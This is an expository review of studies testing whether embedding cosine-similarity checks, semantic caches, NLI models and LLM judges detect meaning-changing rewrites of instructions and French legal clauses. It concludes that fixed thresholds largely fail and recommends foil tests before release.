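Frias audited a check that compares a rewritten instruction with the original and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias tested it on two sets of rewrites. The first came from the project itself and had 26 rewrites that changed the meaning and 5 faithful ones. A separate session produced the second set without access to the first set or the code. That set had 30 rewrites that changed the meaning and 10 faithful ones.

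The check flagged none of the 56 changed rewrites and none of the 15 faithful ones, so it did not distinguish between them. Cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the changed rewrites and from 0.869 to 0.993 for the faithful ones, all far above the threshold. For example, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" scored 0.9608 against a version that began with "Administer".

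A higher threshold would not have fixed the check, because the scores of faithful and changed rewrites overlap almost completely. Frias measured the check's performance with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faithful rewrites accepted and the share of changed rewrites flagged. A check that accepts everything scores 0.5. Even with the threshold that worked best on the test sentences themselves, the check reached only 0.573 on the first set and 0.550 on the second.

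The next table shows the AUROC for four kinds of change.

| Change | Project's own set | Separately written set |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Different quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

All the values are below 0.5, so the encoder tended to place rewrites that changed the meaning closer to the original than faithful rewrites. Weakened obligations and changed quantities had the worst values, which fits other tests where hedges and altered digits had little effect on cosines. Each value is based on few sentences, so the order of the rows could change with more data.

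The main result is firmer. The check caught none of the 56 rewrites. If those rewrites are typical of what it receives, this is compatible with a true detection rate of at most about 5%. But the result concerns only one system, and that system's encoder, a shortened version of nomic-embed-text-v1.5, was also the weakest in the matched experiment.

Stronger encoders did not do much better at the similarity thresholds used in practice. Frias took five thresholds from software and vendors' advice (0.30, 0.40, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95) and applied each to all nine configurations on both tasks of the matched set. Balanced accuracy over these 90 combinations ranged from 0.450 to 0.700, with a median of 0.525.

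### Why no single threshold works

The best threshold depends on how many words the two texts share. For the invented encoder in the discussion of matched tests, cosine rises with overlap and drops by 0.10 when the meaning is reversed. At high overlap, paraphrases score 0.89 and reversals 0.79, so a threshold of 0.84 separates them. At low overlap, the scores are 0.62 and 0.52, so a threshold of 0.57 does. Using 0.84 everywhere rejects all the low-overlap paraphrases, and using 0.57 everywhere accepts all the high-overlap reversals.

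The best threshold also depends on overlap for real encoders. In Frias's matched set, the best threshold at high overlap differed from the best one at low overlap by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.264. Using one threshold for both lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. A check that receives only the cosine doesn't have the information needed to choose the right threshold.

Thresholds also do not carry over between encoders. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) used a cosine threshold of 0.55 for MiniLM. With gte-base, the average cosine between two random questions is higher than that, so nearly every pair would count as a match. The equivalent threshold for gte-base was 0.85.

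Xin and Abouelseoud measured how well caches with a fixed threshold performed on 60,000 chatbot questions and 150,000 search queries. The table shows the share of all requests that the cache answered and the share of all requests that it answered wrongly.

| Threshold | Chatbot: answered | Chatbot: wrong | Search: answered | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
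| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

These error rates are overestimates, because the datasets count a reuse as wrong whenever the two questions belong to different groups, even if the same answer fits both. Based on a sample that one annotator checked by hand, Xin and Abouelseoud estimate that more than 80% of the "wrong" reuses at a cosine of 0.97 or above were fine, such as two searches for the same credit card login with the words reordered. Between 0.80 and 0.97, the labels were more reliable for chatbot questions than for search queries, where 40% of the "wrong" reuses were acceptable. After these corrections, roughly a fifth of search requests still get an unsuitable answer at 0.80, though this estimate rests on only 50 checked queries in that range.

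AWS's *Impact and benchmarks* reports results on the same chatbot data with a different encoder. Raising the threshold from 0.75 to 0.99 cut the share of requests answered from the cache from 90.3% to 23.5%, but the accuracy of those answers rose only from 91.2% to 92.1%. Either cosine similarity is a weak predictor of correctness in this range, or faulty labels make the improvement look smaller than it is.

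### Do the obvious repairs work?

Frias tried three repairs on the rewritten instructions: a stronger encoder (mxbai), a rule that combined the cosine with token Jaccard so that the threshold could vary with overlap, and an NLI model that read both sentences together. Frias fitted the first two on the matched set and left them unchanged for the test.

| Repair | Measure | Project's own set | Separately written set |
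|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger encoder | Balanced accuracy | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Cosine and overlap combined | Balanced accuracy | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| NLI model | AUROC | 0.831 | 0.533 |

The rule that used overlap seemed to work on the project's own sentences but performed close to chance on the others. Frias attributes this to differences between the sets in how wording related to meaning. A team that tested the rule only on its own sentences would have released it.

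The samples are too small to measure this drop precisely. The project's own set has five faithful rewrites, so each one is worth 0.10 of the balanced accuracy. The standard error is roughly 0.1 on either set, so the fall from 0.750 to 0.533 is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference. The NLI model's 95% interval on the separately written set, 0.36 to 0.71, is also consistent with a modest ability. These results are a good reason to distrust the repairs, but they don't prove that the repairs are useless.

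Studies of caches use larger samples. Schroeder and colleagues learn a separate similarity threshold for each stored question from earlier matches, and report reusing up to 12.5 times as many answers as existing methods. When Xin and Abouelseoud ran the method in their own test, it made very few errors but answered at most 3.6% of requests from the cache, because each stored question needs several matches before the cache can use it.

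Xin and Abouelseoud's approach returns the stored answer when the cosine similarity is 0.97 or above. Between that and a lower limit such as 0.80, a small cross-encoder reads the new question and the stored answer together and decides whether to return that answer. With a ready-made cross-encoder, the approach beat a fixed threshold on the chatbot questions but was mostly worse on the search queries. After the cross-encoder was trained on each dataset's own examples, the approach beat the fixed threshold in all 18 settings tested across three datasets. At the same error rate, it answered at most 6.9 percentage points more requests than a fixed threshold.

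Training on a system's own data can also worsen performance when the data change. On customer-support messages to the telecom company Comcast, training lowered the cross-encoder's AUROC from 0.864 to 0.678. In the earlier messages used for training, 1.0% of the candidate answers were reusable, compared with 5.2% in the later messages used for testing.

### LexFlip: small edits to legal clauses

Legal text is a demanding case for such checks, because replacing "must" with "may" can remove a duty. Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, made 373 altered clauses from two Quebec laws, the Automobile Insurance Act and the Highway Safety Code. The clauses are in French, and each has one edit that changes its legal force:

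- "must" becomes "may", or the reverse
- "the insured" and "the insurer" change places
- an amount becomes ten times larger
- a negation disappears
- "before" becomes "after", or "all" becomes "some"

Some further edits change connectives, such as "and" to "or". The original and the edited clause have an average token Jaccard of 0.93.

Baral scored each clause *s* against itself, its edited copy *s*′ and an unrelated clause *u* from the same laws. The margin is the share of a method's range that the edit uses up:

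margin = ( *m*(*s*, *s*) − *m*(*s*, *s*′) ) / ( *m*(*s*, *s*) − *m*(*s*, *u*) )

The margin is 1 if a method scores the edited clause like an unrelated one, and 0 if the edit doesn't change the score.

| Method | Same clause | Edited clause | Unrelated clause | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI in both directions | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 |
| Language model as judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 |
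| Token Jaccard | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 |
| LaBSE | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 |
| Sentence-CamemBERT, a French encoder | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.316 | 0.024 |
| BERTScore with CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 |

BERTScore compares two texts word by word, using vectors from a language model. The seven encoder and BERTScore methods all had margins between 0.022 and 0.039, lower than the margin for a plain count of shared words.

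The NLI method takes the lower of the probabilities that the first clause entails the second and that the second entails the first. Both directions matter because a duty to do something normally implies permission to do it, but permission does not imply a duty. Using either direction alone gave a margin below 0.5.

The language model that judged the pairs was also uneven, giving an average rating of 4.72 out of ten when a duty became a permission and 8.02 when a permission became a duty. Similarly, models that rate the certainty of scientific claims have been found to detect weakening more readily than strengthening.

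Baral acknowledges weaknesses in the NLI result. NLI training data contain many negations, antonyms and changed quantifiers, so the model may recognize the form of these edits without tracking their legal effect. The test also includes no paraphrases or harmless edits of the same size, and no lawyers checked the labels. Frias's NLI model is a further reason for caution, because it did well on one set of sentences and no better than chance on another.

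A second experiment shows that a good foil score does not guarantee good performance on real text. Baral used 297 insurance clauses that a language model had simplified and five law students had rated for how well they preserved legal meaning. On held-out clauses, the NLI method's scores correlated with the ratings at 0.395, about the same as LaBSE's at 0.409. The change in length alone correlated with the ratings at 0.641, because the most common fault was omission. The students often disagreed, which limits how well any method can match their average.

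### Using foil tests before release

Developers can use foils to test whether a similarity check misses the errors that matter for their product. For a system that rewrites medical instructions, these would include reversed actions, weakened obligations and changed doses. The test needs to use the same encoder, settings and threshold as the finished product, because a good AUROC doesn't guarantee accurate decisions at a given threshold. The strongest encoders in Frias's matched set separated reversals from close paraphrases well, but no configuration exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.700 at any of the five thresholds.

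Frias recommends that a component's tests include pairs with similar wording but different decisions, and pairs with different wording but the same decision. None of the four software test suites in the audit had a pair of the first kind, so none could have exposed the failure with "withhold" and "administer".

A failure on such pairs is a good reason not to let the check approve text on its own. A pass is less conclusive, because it covers only the kinds of edit in the test. It also doesn't show how many errors will occur in use, which depends on how often the meaning changes. For example, if 100 of 10,000 rewrites change the meaning, a check that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the faithful ones has a balanced accuracy of 0.85, but it raises 80 correct alarms and 990 false ones. This problem would not be apparent in a foil test with equal numbers of faithful and changed sentences.

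Baral suggests using automatic scores to decide which clauses people should review first, not to certify that a clause is safe. Setting the review order also requires a foil test, because a score can rank clauses in the wrong order. With the encoder in Frias's audit, a reviewer who started with the lowest cosines would have seen most of the faithful rewrites before the rewrites that changed "must" to "should".
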